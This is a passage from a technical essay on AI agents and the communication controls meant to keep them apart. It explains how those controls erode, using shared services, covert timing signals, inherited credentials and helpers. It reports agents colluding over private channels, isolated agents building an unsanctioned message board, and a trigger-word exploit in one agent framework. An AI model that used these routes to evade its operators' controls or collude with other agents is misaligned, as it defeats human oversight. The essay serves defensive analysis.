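# How enforced communication graphs among AI agents erode, and whether the erosion can be caught in time

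## What an enforced communication graph is and what counts as erosion

An enforced communication graph is a fixed set of links between AI agents that an organisation maintains by technical means, so that each agent can send information only to the agents its operator has chosen. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop and can act by calling tools, which are functions such as a web search, a database query or a payment form. Many systems also have an orchestrator and a gateway. The orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a job among the other agents and collects their results. The gateway is a server that checks every message or tool call that passes through it against a list of rules.

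*Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a multi-agent system as a directed graph in which agents are points and an arrow from one agent to another means that the first can send messages to the second. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation but warns that the declared graph, which the operator knows before deployment, shows only which messages are possible, while routing and the task determine which ones matter. Anyone judging whether a graph still holds therefore needs to distinguish three graphs.

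The permitted graph is the list of which agent may send information to which, as the operator's policy states it. The enforced graph consists of the direct links that the technical controls let through. The effective graph is who can in fact get information to whom, counting shared services and relaying agents. (A shared service is a system that several agents use for its own purpose, such as a package repository, ticket tracker or log.)

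A mismatch between the permitted and the enforced graph is a configuration error, and comparing the two lists will find it. The effective graph is harder to determine because it can include links that the enforced graph lacks, even when every control works correctly. NIST, the US standards institute, describes flow control in its catalogue of security controls as regulating where information can travel, "without regard to subsequent accesses to that information". A gateway can correctly let an agent write to a shared log while another control, or none, determines who can read it. In 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to isolate exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. The evaluation group METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 of these agents, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they built the board inside a package service. Li, Huang and colleagues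 (2025) argue on general grounds in *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* that the core problem is governing the flow of information and that permission is only part of it.

### The running example

Twelve agents handle a company's purchasing in three cells of four. Buyers P1 to P4 place orders, payers Q1 to Q4 release the money, and auditors R1 to R4 check both. Each agent may message any other agent in its cell. The only links between cells are one-way, from P1 to Q1 for orders and from Q1 to R1 for payment records.

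Direction matters, so P1 to Q1 and Q1 to P1 count as separate pairs. Twelve agents make 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs. Each of the three cells has 4 × 3 = 12 direct pairs, which makes 36, and the two links between cells bring the total to 38.

| From | To buyers | To payers | To auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 12 pairs, all direct | 16 pairs, 1 direct | 16 pairs, none direct |
| Payers | 16 pairs, forbidden | 12 pairs, all direct | 16 pairs, 1 direct |
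| Auditors | 16 pairs, forbidden | 16 pairs, forbidden | 12 pairs, all direct |

The 48 backward pairs are forbidden pairs, which means the policy prohibits information from travelling between them by any route. An auditor who could brief a buyer might reveal which invoices the audit will sample. The other 46 pairs without a direct link all run forwards, and the policy allows relays between them because the work relies on them. For example, P3's order reaches Q2 through P1 and Q1. On the first day, the gateway passes messages for exactly the 38 direct pairs and the cells share no service, so the enforced graph matches the permitted one and no backward pair has a route.

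### Why operators restrict links, and what it costs

One reason is that errors spread from one agent to another. An agent that receives a wrong figure may repeat it in its own output, and the next reader then finds what look like two sources for it. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) treats the communication graph as determining which paths unsupported claims take. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines the end point of this process, false consensus, as the state in which an error's spread across a system's agents has passed a set threshold and stayed above it for a set number of rounds.

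How much the graph contributes is less clear than the headline numbers suggest. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four team designs across 260 configurations. It reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked in isolation and 4.4-fold in teams under an orchestrator. Those figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, while the rate of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The worst design also had no links between its working agents, so the comparison supports having a checking point (Q1 could be one) more than it supports cutting links. The *MESA* experiments are better evidence for restricting links. Li and colleagues corrupted messages on one link at a time, and the top 20% of links accounted for more than half of the successful attacks on average.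 If harm concentrates like that, it makes sense to keep the links between cells few and watch them closely.

Operators also fear collusion. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents in a cooperative team a private channel, with no instruction to misuse it, and repeated this with nineteen models. With eleven of the models, the pair gained an advantage over its teammates relative to a control without the channel. This is weak evidence, because about half the models would show some advantage by chance if the channel had no effect. A second language model graded the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the score rose by a point or more for only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, it gained an advantage with fifteen of the nineteen models. So agents that already have a reason to collude can use a private link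 to do so, but there is only weak evidence that the link itself gives them a reason. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person should both make a payment and check it. NIST says its purpose is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so a cheat needs a partner. The rule protects a system only to the extent that this partner is hard to recruit and instruct, which among agents depends on the communication links. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents and scores a system by the smallest number of qualified signers that an attacker must compromise. It also matters who the partner is. In a hospital scenario that Nakamura and colleagues built, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reached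 their aims more reliably than coalitions of department agents. This is a reason to block communication between buyers and payers in both directions.

When a graph restricts which agents can communicate directly, some information has to pass through other agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated a strict rule under which an agent that has touched sensitive data counts as sensitive from then on, so a control might block its later tool calls. Under this rule, relaying information spreads the sensitive label to more agents. With five working agents and a task of twenty calls, four of them sensitive, a star-shaped graph put about 5 percentage points more of the calls under the label than direct links would have, a hierarchy about 4 and a ring about 3. A fully connected graph added none. Across nine graph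 shapes, denser graphs tended to add fewer labelled calls (rank correlation −0.96). The simulation contained no language model, so it measured how far labels spread but not the quality of the work. Denser graphs also have more links to watch. Connecting all twelve agents of the example would take 132 one-way links instead of 38.

In tests with real models, limiting which agents can communicate has helped on some tasks and hurt on others. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that teams with links between all members beat a single agent by 9.2%, while teams whose members could talk only to an orchestrator gained 0.2%. On financial analysis, the orchestrator teams came out ahead, at 80.8% against 74.5%. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5, date from 2025. *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025)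 reports the best accuracy on a multiple-choice exam at moderate sparsity. The survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), describes how researchers explain such results. They plant errors on questions the agents first answered correctly and supply the right answers on questions the agents first answered wrongly. They find that sparse links weaken the influence of both the errors and the corrections.

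In the purchasing company, P1 and Q1 therefore carry everybody's traffic, and the people who run the other agents will eventually want to bypass them.

### What counts as erosion

Erosion is the growth of the effective graph beyond the permitted graph over time, through changes or uses that nobody judged as changes to the graph. The term has a precedent in software engineering, where *Understanding Software Architecture Erosion* (2021) uses it for the divergence between the architecture designers intended and the one programmers implemented, and credits the first definition to Perry and Wolf some thirty years earlier. There too, the divergence builds up from small violations.

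Erosion has to be measured against every path the permitted links already allow, including paths through relays. For example, the policy lists no link between P3 and Q2, but P3 reaching Q2 doesn't count as erosion because it could already do so through relays on the first day.

A break-in counts as erosion. If Q3 finds a bug in the gateway and uses it to write to P2, the effective graph gains a forbidden pair through a use that nobody judged. The break-in should still have its own entry in the records, because the fix is a patch and no review of permissions would have caught it. By contrast, erosion through new tools, helpers (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work) or exceptions usually leaves every control working as configured.

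An approved redesign does not count as erosion. If the operators decide that auditors should report back to buyers and amend the policy to allow it, the permitted graph changes along with the effective one. But an approval covers only what the reviewers considered. If they approved only the link from R1 to P1 without considering which other agents could now send through it, the additional pairs of agents that can communicate count as erosion.

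A covert channel counts as erosion if it lets one agent reach another that it had no route to before. For example, Q1 could acknowledge P1's orders quickly for "yes" and slowly for "no", and so answer a buyer over a link that the policy made one-way. This is erosion whether Q1 intends the signal or P1 merely learns to read the delays. If P1 and P2 hide a code in their everyday messages, the graph does not erode, because they were already allowed to talk. Hidden codes like this are a problem for content monitoring.

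The hard case is a forbidden link that has been open since the first day but never used. Suppose the installer left a stray gateway rule that lets R2 write to P4. The controls have allowed this link from the start, so the set of permitted links has not grown. The link appears in traffic only when R2 first writes to P4, and no setting changes that day. An operator who compares configurations from week to week will see no difference, and one who watches messages will not see the link until the first message has been sent.

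There are good reasons for both readings. When Li and colleagues rank links in *MESA*, they score only those whose messages some agent consumes before the job is finished, and leave out links that are open but inert. That is sensible for deciding where to put a monitor, but it doesn't support a guarantee that auditors cannot reach buyers, because R2 may find the rule tomorrow. Yet if the effective graph included every unused channel from the start, it would not grow when agents discovered that they could leave notes in a package service, and the clearest examples of erosion would fall outside the definition.

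It is probably most workable to treat an idle open link as a defect of the starting state and to date erosion from the link's first use. Any calculation of who can reach whom should count the link as open even while it is idle. This approach only works if somebody compares the enforced graph with the permitted one before the agents start, because otherwise nobody can later tell whether a link was open from the start or opened afterward.

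### What counts as a coalition

A coalition is a set of agents that coordinate on an aim nobody assigned to any of them, over links that the policy's designers did not intend them to have.

A coalition differs from mere contact in its aim. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the strategic direction of what agents do. If Q2 reads a note that R3 left in a shared log, the two have been in contact, and the graph has eroded if that pair was previously closed. They form a coalition only once they work towards a shared aim. Contact and coalition are easy to confuse. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent on the private channel claims a task and proposes that the pair avoid duplicating work. The pair's aim is the assigned one, so by the definition above this is only contact over an unwanted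 link.

The links distinguish a coalition from assigned teamwork, and also from misconduct among agents that were free to talk. Four buyers who divide a list of suppliers among themselves are doing their job. OpenAI similarly objects to agents with different tasks finding their own way to collaborate, but not to communication between agents in itself, since it deploys teams that talk while working on the same task.

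Nakamura and colleagues define collusion by the damage it does, without reference to the links between agents. Let F be the whole team's score on its assigned task. A group of at least two agents is Δ-collusive if its choices, with everyone else's held fixed, lower F by at least Δ from what the team achieves in normal operation. By this definition, P1 and P2 collude when they rig the choice of supplier together, even though no control on the graph could have stopped them.

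The measure can also miss a group that has formed but not yet done harm. The same researchers observed agents that used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose innocent actions, a pattern they call "collusion on paper". If such agents planned over a forbidden link, they are already a coalition, and this is the stage when an operator would most like to find them.

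## Working out who can reach whom

An operator can compute the effective graph by listing every place where information can be stored, along with which agents can write to it and which can read from it. The computation is quick enough to run before every change to the system. It is harder to make the list complete and to decide how seriously to take the result.

### From permissions to reachable pairs

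The operator first lists the agents and every place where one agent could leave something for another to find, such as inboxes, logs, ticket trackers, package repositories, caches and shared memory. For each place, the operator records which agents can write to it and which can read it. The safest rule is to count any agent that can leave a visible trace as a writer, because an agent allowed only to name a file can still put a sentence in the name. The operator then draws a link from each writer to every other agent that can read the same place. Finally, the operator takes each agent in turn, finds the agents it links to, then the agents those link to, and continues until a round adds no new agents.

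On the first day, the purchasing company's only shared places are its twelve inboxes. Each inbox has one reader, so linking its writers to that reader reproduces the 38 direct links. If every agent relays what it receives, each buyer can reach all 11 other agents, each payer 7, and each auditor only the other 3 auditors. That makes 4 × (11 + 7 + 3) = 84 reachable pairs, which is all 132 ordered pairs except the 48 forbidden ones.

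Suppose auditor R2 keeps finding unclear orders, and an operator lets it write to P3 to ask about them. A search from R1 used to stop after reaching the other three auditors, but now it runs for five rounds.

| Round | Agents that R1 newly reaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | R2, R3, R4 |
| 2 | P3 |
| 3 | P1, P2, P4 |
| 4 | Q1 |
| 5 | Q2, Q3, Q4 |

Searches starting from the other agents also reach every agent. All 132 pairs are now reachable, including the 48 forbidden ones, though the number of direct links has risen only from 38 to 39.

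The new link has this effect because it closes a loop. Orders already ran from buyers to payers and records from payers to auditors, so one link from the auditors back to the buyers lets information circulate among all twelve agents. The number of links is a poor guide to erosion, since a new link from P2 to Q3 would also bring the direct links to 39 but leave the reachable pairs at 84.

Permissions on a shared service can have equally uneven effects. Suppose all twelve agents in the original graph write to an activity log that only the auditors read. The log adds 31 direct pairs, all running forwards, but no new reachable pairs. If an operator then lets P4 read the log to look into a late payment, that adds only 8 direct pairs but makes all 132 pairs reachable.

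The graph that the operator searches should also contain every link that was open at any time within the period for which agents and services keep what they receive. Suppose R2 can write to Q4 only on Monday, and Q4 can write to P3 only on Tuesday. Neither day's graph contains a route from R2 to P3, but Q4 may still have on Tuesday what it read on Monday. Combining links from different times produces some false alarms. If the two links had opened in the opposite order, the search would still report a route from R2 to P3, although no note could have travelled along it.

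### When agents can pass on their permissions

The search above takes the permissions as fixed, but agents often hold permissions they can pass on, such as an access token that a helper inherits. The take-grant model covers this case. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) presents an early version. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) restates it with different labels and without one of the original rules.

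The model draws a system as a graph with two kinds of point: subjects, which can act, and objects, which cannot. An arrow from x to y carries the rights that x holds over y. Besides ordinary rights such as reading and writing, there are two special ones, take and grant. Four rules change the graph:

- **Take.** If x holds the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y holds.
- **Grant.** If x holds the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.
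- **Create.** A subject can make a new subject or object and hold any rights over it.
- **Remove.** A subject can give up rights that it holds.

An agent has something like the take right if it can read another agent's stored credentials, and it has the grant right if it can hand a token to a helper. Starting the helper is a create operation.

A grant right from Q1 to R1 lets permissions move in both directions if the two agents cooperate. Suppose R1 may write to a notice board and Q1 may not. Q1 creates a folder over which it holds both take and grant rights, then gives R1 the grant right over the folder. R1 puts its notice-board permission into the folder, and Q1 takes the permission out. Snyder works through the same four moves with abstract points. In practice, the folder could be a file that holds an access token.

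Lipton and Snyder showed that in a system made up only of subjects, a subject can acquire a right if some subject already holds it and an unbroken chain of take and grant rights connects the two, whichever way the arrows point. Where the chain runs through passive objects, the arrows have to follow certain patterns, but a program can still check them in time proportional to the size of the graph. The result covers every future state, even if agents create any number of helpers. An operator should therefore treat a cluster of agents that can delegate to one another as a single holder of all their permissions.

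This result assumes that everybody cooperates. Snyder also analyses theft, in which the owner of a right never grants it to anyone. A thief then succeeds only if it can gain the take right over an owner. In the folder example, R1 could block Q1 by refusing to put its permission into the folder, because nobody holds the take right over R1. Snyder's analysis still allows owners to help in other ways, since someone could trick them into it.

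### How information travels without permission

A user can learn what is in a file without permission to read it. *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979) gives the example of two users, Baker and Charlie, who share a mailbox. Baker has no right to read Charlie's file, but Charlie can copy the file into the mailbox, where Baker reads it. The copy may be incomplete, and it does not change when Charlie updates the original. An operator who later closes the mailbox cannot take back what Baker has already read.

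Bishop and Snyder describe such transfers with four rules. In each rule, x ends up with information from z, and y stands between them.

| Rule | Diagram in words | Who must be able to act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | x reads y; z writes y | x and z | R1 writes to a log that P4 reads |
| Pass | y reads z; y writes x | y | Q1 reads an order folder and writes to the audit archive |
| Spy | x reads y; y reads z | x and y | P1 reads the working notes of P3, which reads a supplier file |
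| Find | z writes y; y writes x | y and z | R2 writes into P3's memory, and P3 writes to the buyers' folder |

The post rule covers shared services because it allows the intermediary to be passive. Two agents can communicate through a log, for example, without the log forwarding anything. The other three rules require the intermediary to be a subject, so they describe agents that relay information. The step in the procedure that links every writer to every reader applies the post rule, and the search that follows assumes that agents relay.

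When permissions are fixed, x can get information from z if x may read z directly, or if a chain of reads and writes carries the information to x and no two passive objects are next to each other in the chain. If auditors can write only to a log and buyers can read only a dashboard, nothing travels from auditors to buyers unless something copies the log to the dashboard. A nightly job that does this counts as an active subject, even though it contains no language model. Bishop and Snyder let whoever models a system decide what counts as active. An operator who marks a ticket tracker as passive, forgetting that it forwards tickets by email, will miss routes.

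Transfers of permissions and transfers of information can also combine. In Bishop and Snyder's example, a third user, Abel, uses the take right over Baker to acquire Baker's permission to read the mailbox. Charlie then posts a file, perhaps believing that only Baker will see it, and Abel reads it too. Some pairs are reachable only through such a mixture, so checking permissions and information separately would miss them. Bishop and Snyder prove that any mixed route can be reordered so that all the permission transfers come first, and that a program can test a given pair in time proportional to the size of the graph.

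Whether this applies to working systems depends on how well the four rules fit them. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, applied the model to an existing computer system and concluded that the model could reveal security flaws there, but only with the proper extensions. Bishop and Snyder likewise call their information rules a sample and expect some systems to allow transfers that the rules leave out.

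### When agents can change the rules

Take-grant has a fast test because its rules for changing permissions are few and fixed. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) had already shown that no such test exists for systems in general. The paper represents a system as a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The table is changed by a set of commands, each of which checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects.

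Harrison and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can ever leak to a subject that should not have it. A table that can grow without limit, together with commands that test and rewrite it, can carry out any computation, so predicting a leak is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

The theorem does not rule out proving a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues stress this and give an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where each command performs a single operation, though they call such systems "not terribly realistic". In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li report two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about these restricted systems. The take-grant model is the more useful exception because it allows delegation and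 unlimited creation and still has a fast safety test.

The important distinction for an operator is between agents that only use the rules and agents that can change them. If permissions can change only by take, grant, create and remove, the operator can work out in advance which agents could ever reach which others. If an agent can edit the gateway's rules, or write an automation that grants permissions under conditions it chooses, the operator loses that guarantee. It may still be possible to prove who can reach whom in a particular system, but the operator can't count on it.

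The operator can still compute who can reach whom today, however the permissions came about, but can no longer forecast who will be able to reach whom later. A reasonable safeguard is to hold every proposed rule change until the search has run on the resulting graph. This works only if agents cannot change the program that holds the changes back. Limiting the number of agents and shared places would make the forecast possible in principle, since the table could then take only finitely many forms. But if each of the 132 pairs can be open or closed, there are 2^132 possible graphs, or about 5 × 10^39, which is far too many to check one by one. It is more practical to keep the gateway's rules out of the agents' reach.

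### How many agents have to cooperate

The worst-case search tends to flag almost everything. Once the link from R2 to P3 is open, the search reports 132 reachable pairs, and it will report the same number whether the operators add one more link or fifty. It also treats a route through four agents busy with their own tasks as equal to a direct link. An operator who gets the same alarm every week will probably stop reading it.

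Bishop and Snyder concede that assuming perfect cooperation may be prudent but is perhaps unrealistic. They suggest counting the subjects that must take part in a transfer, because a large group is harder to recruit than a small one. Snyder works out this count for permissions by drawing a second graph that connects two subjects if one can leave a right where the other can pick it up. The smallest number of conspirators equals the number of subjects on the shortest path in this graph. In *Conspiracy and Information Flow in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop (1996) derives the necessary and sufficient number of actors for transferring information.

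After the R2 to P3 link opens, the shortest route from R1 to P1 is R1 → R2 → P3 → P1, because that link is the only one from the auditors back to the buyers. The route requires four agents to act: R1 writes the message, R2 and P3 relay it, and P1 reads it. The same calculation for all 48 newly opened pairs gives the following result.

| Agents that must act, including both ends | Newly opened pairs | Example |
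|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | R2 to P3 |
| 3 | 6 | R1 to P3 |
| 4 | 11 | R1 to P1 |
| 5 | 12 | R1 to Q1 |
| 6 | 18 | R1 to Q2 |

These counts keep changing after the number of reachable pairs has stopped changing. If the operators also let R1 write to P1, the total stays at 132, but R1 to P1 now takes two agents instead of four, and no pair needs more than five. If they instead give all twelve agents a shared log to read and write, every pair needs only two. By this measure the shared log is much worse than the R2 to P3 link, although the plain search gives the same total for both.

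The count also helps after a leak. Bishop applies his results to a network to narrow down who could have taken part in a theft. If R1's audit plan turns up in P1's notes and the link from R2 to P3 was the only way back, then both R2 and P3 must have relayed something, while R3 and R4 may have had no part in it. This reasoning requires a record of which links were open at the time. Snyder points out that conspirators can delete the rights they used, and he leaves open how to identify the conspirators from the graph that remains.

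Larger groups may not always be harder to recruit, for two reasons. First, an agent can relay a message without knowing it. If P3's job includes copying every question it receives into a summary for the other buyers, it will carry R1's message to P1 without any persuasion. Operators should therefore note which agents routinely forward material and leave them out when estimating how hard a route would be to use. Second, agents running on the same model with similar instructions may respond to a request in similar ways. If R2 agrees to pass something on, P3 is more likely to agree too, so a route through four agents may be only slightly harder to use than a route through three. The count is useful for ranking routes for review, but it doesn't give the probability that anyone will use them.

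### Flows that must pass a checkpoint

Some policies allow information to travel between two groups only if it passes through a particular agent. In the purchasing company, details of an order may reach the auditors only through Q1, which matches them to a payment. A simple test is to delete Q1 from the graph and repeat the search. On the first day, no buyer can reach any auditor with Q1 deleted. If all the buyers can write to a log that the auditors read, every buyer can still reach every auditor (16 pairs in all), so the log bypasses Q1.

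The test finds only routes that appear in the operator's list of places. Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) defines the requirement by what each party can observe, so an unlisted route also counts as a violation. Rushby starts from Goguen and Meseguer's idea of noninterference. One party does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first party's actions would change nothing the second party sees.

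Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts network traffic. Plain text enters on the "Red" side, and traffic leaves for the network on the "Black" side. Message bodies must pass through an encryption unit, but headers go through a bypass because the network has to read them. Ordinary noninterference cannot express this policy, because forbidding Red to interfere with Black would also block the encrypted messages, while allowing it would let plain text through. The policy is intransitive, meaning Red may influence the encryption unit and the unit may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly.

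Rushby's solution, taken from Haigh and Young, is to delete only the actions that could not have reached the observer through permitted steps. The procedure works backwards through the sequence of actions, keeping a set of parties that starts with only the observer. If the policy lets the acting party directly influence some member of the set, the action stays and the acting party joins the set. Otherwise the action is deleted. The system satisfies the policy if, for every possible sequence of actions, the observer would see the same thing after the shortened sequence as after the full one.

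Suppose P1 sends an order, Q1 records a payment, P1 sends a second order, and then R1 looks at its screen. Working backwards, we remove the second order because P1 may not influence R1 directly. We keep Q1's payment record because Q1 may influence R1, and we add Q1 to the set. We then keep the first order because P1 may influence Q1. R1 may therefore see traces of the first order, but its screen must look the same whether or not P1 sent the second. If the screen differs, some information reached R1 without going through Q1.

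Nobody can run this test on every sequence, so Rushby also proves that checking the access table is enough. Whenever u can change something that v can observe, the policy must allow u to influence v directly. The proof assumes three things about the controls: what an agent gets back from an action depends only on what that agent is allowed to observe, any new content the action leaves behind also depends only on what the agent is allowed to observe, and the action changes only things the agent is allowed to change. A cache that affects an agent's answers but is not listed among the things the agent can read would break these assumptions.

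In the purchasing company, the policy for this check is the list of 38 permitted links, plus each agent's permission to influence itself. The R2 to P3 link fails immediately, because R2 can write to an inbox that P3 reads and the pair is not on the list. If an operator approves the link by adding it to the list, the check passes again, and only the search for reachable pairs would show that the approval opened 48 forbidden pairs. An operator therefore needs the check to find links that nobody approved and the search to see what an approval would do.

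Rushby's result does not cover whether the checkpoint does its job. He treats what the encryption unit must do as a separate problem, and a payer that forwarded every order to the auditors word for word would satisfy the policy. His theorem about access tables also assumes that the tables do not change. For systems where the tables can change, he recommends separately verifying each operation that changes them, which is feasible only if agents cannot add new operations.

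## Judging a request for a tool, an integration or a helper

Requests to change a multi-agent system rarely mention communication. A buyer asks for a ticket tracker, or a team wants to let its auditors start helpers for a long reconciliation. Either request can add a place where one agent leaves information for another, and the search for reachable pairs accounts for that place only if somebody has listed it. Judging a request therefore mostly means finding the places it would add.

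### Four questions about a tool

A reviewer can ask four questions about any tool or integration, in this order:

1. Does the tool keep anything after a call ends?
2. Which other agents can read what it keeps, and which can write to it?
3. Do queries leave traces that other agents can see?
4. Whose credentials does the tool use?

A calculator that runs inside the agent's own session keeps no data, so the review can stop after the first question. Few tools are that simple. Even a currency converter on a company server probably keeps a log of requests and a daily quota.

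The second question has to cover agents that already use the tool. Suppose P3 asks for a ticket tracker that no other agent uses, which adds no link. Three months later, R2 asks for the same tracker. Granting the second request lets R2 write where P3 reads, and all 132 pairs become reachable. Because each request concerns one agent and one ordinary tool, a reviewer would notice the new link only with a record of who already uses the tracker.

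The third question catches tools that seem safe because agents can only query them. Suppose all twelve agents can look up companies in a supplier directory that shows everyone the latest searches. R2 looks up three suppliers before an audit, and P3 sees which ones. Each search writes to a list that the other agents read, so the directory connects the agents as a tracker would, although none of them has permission to edit it. A shared daily quota of lookups can also connect them, because R2 can use it up and P3 will notice that its own lookups fail. That conveys perhaps one yes or no a day, which is enough to tell a buyer whether an audit is due tomorrow. Giving each cell its own quota removes the link.

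A tool can do whatever its account can do, so its credentials matter. Suppose R2 asks for an email connector, and the installer sets it up with the purchasing department's account. R2 can then write into any thread the buyers read, even if R2's own permissions don't include any buyer. The search should use the account's permissions here, because R2's own list leaves out the buyers.

Some tools don't check credentials. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. More than 40% of the servers exposed tools without any authentication. Every agent that can reach the address of an unauthenticated server counts as both a reader and a writer.

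The table applies the questions to four requests, starting each time from the original purchasing system.

| Request | Direct pairs | Reachable pairs | Forbidden pairs now direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 38 | 84 | 0 |
| A log that all twelve write and only auditors read | 69 | 84 | 0 |
| A tracker that P3 and R2 alone read and write | 40 | 132 | 1 |
| A tracker that all twelve read and write | 132 | 132 | 48 |
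| A supplier directory that shows everyone's searches | 132 | 132 | 48 |

The amount of access requested is a poor guide to how many forbidden pairs it will open. The tracker that P3 and R2 share adds only two direct pairs but opens all 48 forbidden pairs, while the log adds 31 direct pairs and opens no forbidden ones.

Reviewers can often grant part of a request. If P3 may only write tickets and R2 may only read them, the tracker adds one forward pair, and the reachable total stays at 84. This works only if P3 can't see R2's activity in the tracker. Notifying a ticket's author when somebody opens or closes it would restore the link from R2 to P3.

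A request for a shell, which is a command line that can run almost any program, is harder to assess. The answer to the second question is every file and service that the shell's account can reach. But refusing a shell makes agents less capable. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon that runs agents and checks their actions against a list of permissions. On a set of 37 command-line tasks, agents solved 27.0% within three attempts without a shell and 41.7% with one. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the same model with every permission check off, solved 59.5%. Eisenach and colleagues had not tuned their system, so better tools might narrow these gaps. For now, an operator who refuses every shell can expect repeated requests, and a shell confined to a private directory without network access may be a workable compromise.

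### What a helper can reach

A request for helpers is a request for agents that do not exist yet, so the reviewer needs a rule for what they will be able to reach. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, addresses a similar problem, namely how separately written programs can cooperate without interfering destructively. In the object-capability model, a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it, such as an address that nobody can forge. There are four ways to come to hold one:

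- By initial conditions, an agent holds references from the moment the system starts. The 38 direct links are of this kind.
- By parenthood, an agent that creates a helper gains a reference to it.
- By endowment, the creator gives the new helper references that it already holds. P3 could give its helper P1's address.
- By introduction, an agent that holds references to two others passes one of them on. P3 could tell P1 how to reach the helper.

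If agents can gain references only from agents that already have them, helpers cannot connect two groups that had no connection before. P3 can pass on only the references it has, and the same is true of its helper.

Suppose P3 starts a helper H1 to compare supplier catalogues, and R2 starts a helper H2 to match invoices. Each helper exchanges messages only with its parent. The system now has 14 agents and 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs. The permitted graph has no entry for the helpers, and the natural policy is to treat each one as a member of its parent's cell. That makes five buyers, four payers and five auditors. Each buyer can reach the 13 other agents, each payer 8 and each auditor 4, so 65 + 32 + 20 = 117 pairs are reachable. The remaining 65 pairs, from payers to buyers and from auditors to buyers or payers, have no route.

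Now suppose the platform starts both helpers in the same working directory. H1 and H2 can read each other's files, which adds two direct pairs and raises the total from 42 to 44. All 182 pairs become reachable, including the 48 pairs that the policy already prohibited among the original twelve agents, even though nobody has changed a gateway rule or given any of the twelve a new tool.

The shortest route from R2 to P3 runs through H2 and H1. If both helpers relay material routinely, only R2 and P3 would need persuading. Files in the directory can outlast the helpers, so an operator has to stop the helpers and delete the directory. Giving each helper its own directory would prevent the problem.

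Neither parent passed on a reference to the other's helper. The platform gave both helpers access to the directory because of where they ran. Security researchers call such access ambient authority. Limiting agents to Miller's four ways of getting a reference protects a system only if the platform grants no ambient authority.

### What current frameworks pass on

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined how three open-source agent frameworks start helpers. Their formal model is a tree in which every helper has exactly one parent. Each helper has a role, and each role has a list of resources that it permits. A memory setting determines whether the helper starts with all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none of it. Cai and colleagues then state three conditions that a correct framework has to maintain:

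- An agent may stop only its own children, except that the main agent may stop any helper.
- A helper's memory stays within its memory setting.
- A helper uses only the resources that its role permits.

OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, violated all three. By default, its helpers received every tool except the four for listing, reading, messaging and starting sessions. They could not message other sessions directly, but they could use the shell, the file system and the web browser. An operator who checked only the messaging tools would conclude that two helpers were isolated, even though they could exchange files.

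One demonstration shows how a helper finds such a route. The researchers told the main agent to read a file in a shared folder and report its contents whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then started a helper whose only task was to tell jokes about history, and changed the file. When they sent the helper the word, it reported the new contents, although nobody had told it about the folder. It had inherited the instruction from the main agent's memory, and its default tools let it open the file.

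Inherited memory can also leak information. If H2 starts with everything R2 remembers, it knows the audit plan, and the plan might turn up anywhere H2 can write.

A helper works from a copy of its parent's memory made when the helper started, so an instruction that the operator later removes from the parent stays in the helper. After closing a link, an operator should restart any helpers that started while the link was open.

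Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses with models from five other companies, which suggests that the fault lies in the framework. They assumed that an attacker already controls one agent, and they showed that each attack can work but did not measure how often it does. Knowing that an attack can work is enough for judging a request, because a route counts as open whether or not anyone has used it.

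The other two frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, did better in some respects. Both start helpers from a prompt written for the task, so helpers inherit less, and neither has the long-lived helper sessions that let one OpenClaw helper stop another. But neither restricts tools by role. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mostly to missing features, so an upgrade that adds those features could remove the advantage.

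Their proposed remedy for outdated memory, a log of changes that a parent and all its helpers can see, needs its own review. If a helper's edits create entries that the other helpers read, the log is a shared service that connects them. They also suggest a version in which the framework checks the log before it accepts a write. The helpers would then not need to read the log, which makes this version safer for an enforced graph.

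### Whose credentials a helper carries

Many systems give a helper its parent's access token, which brings back the question about credentials. Dantuluri and Sundi test systems against four threats, on the assumption that an attacker controls everything the model writes:

| Threat | Example in the purchasing company |
|---|---|
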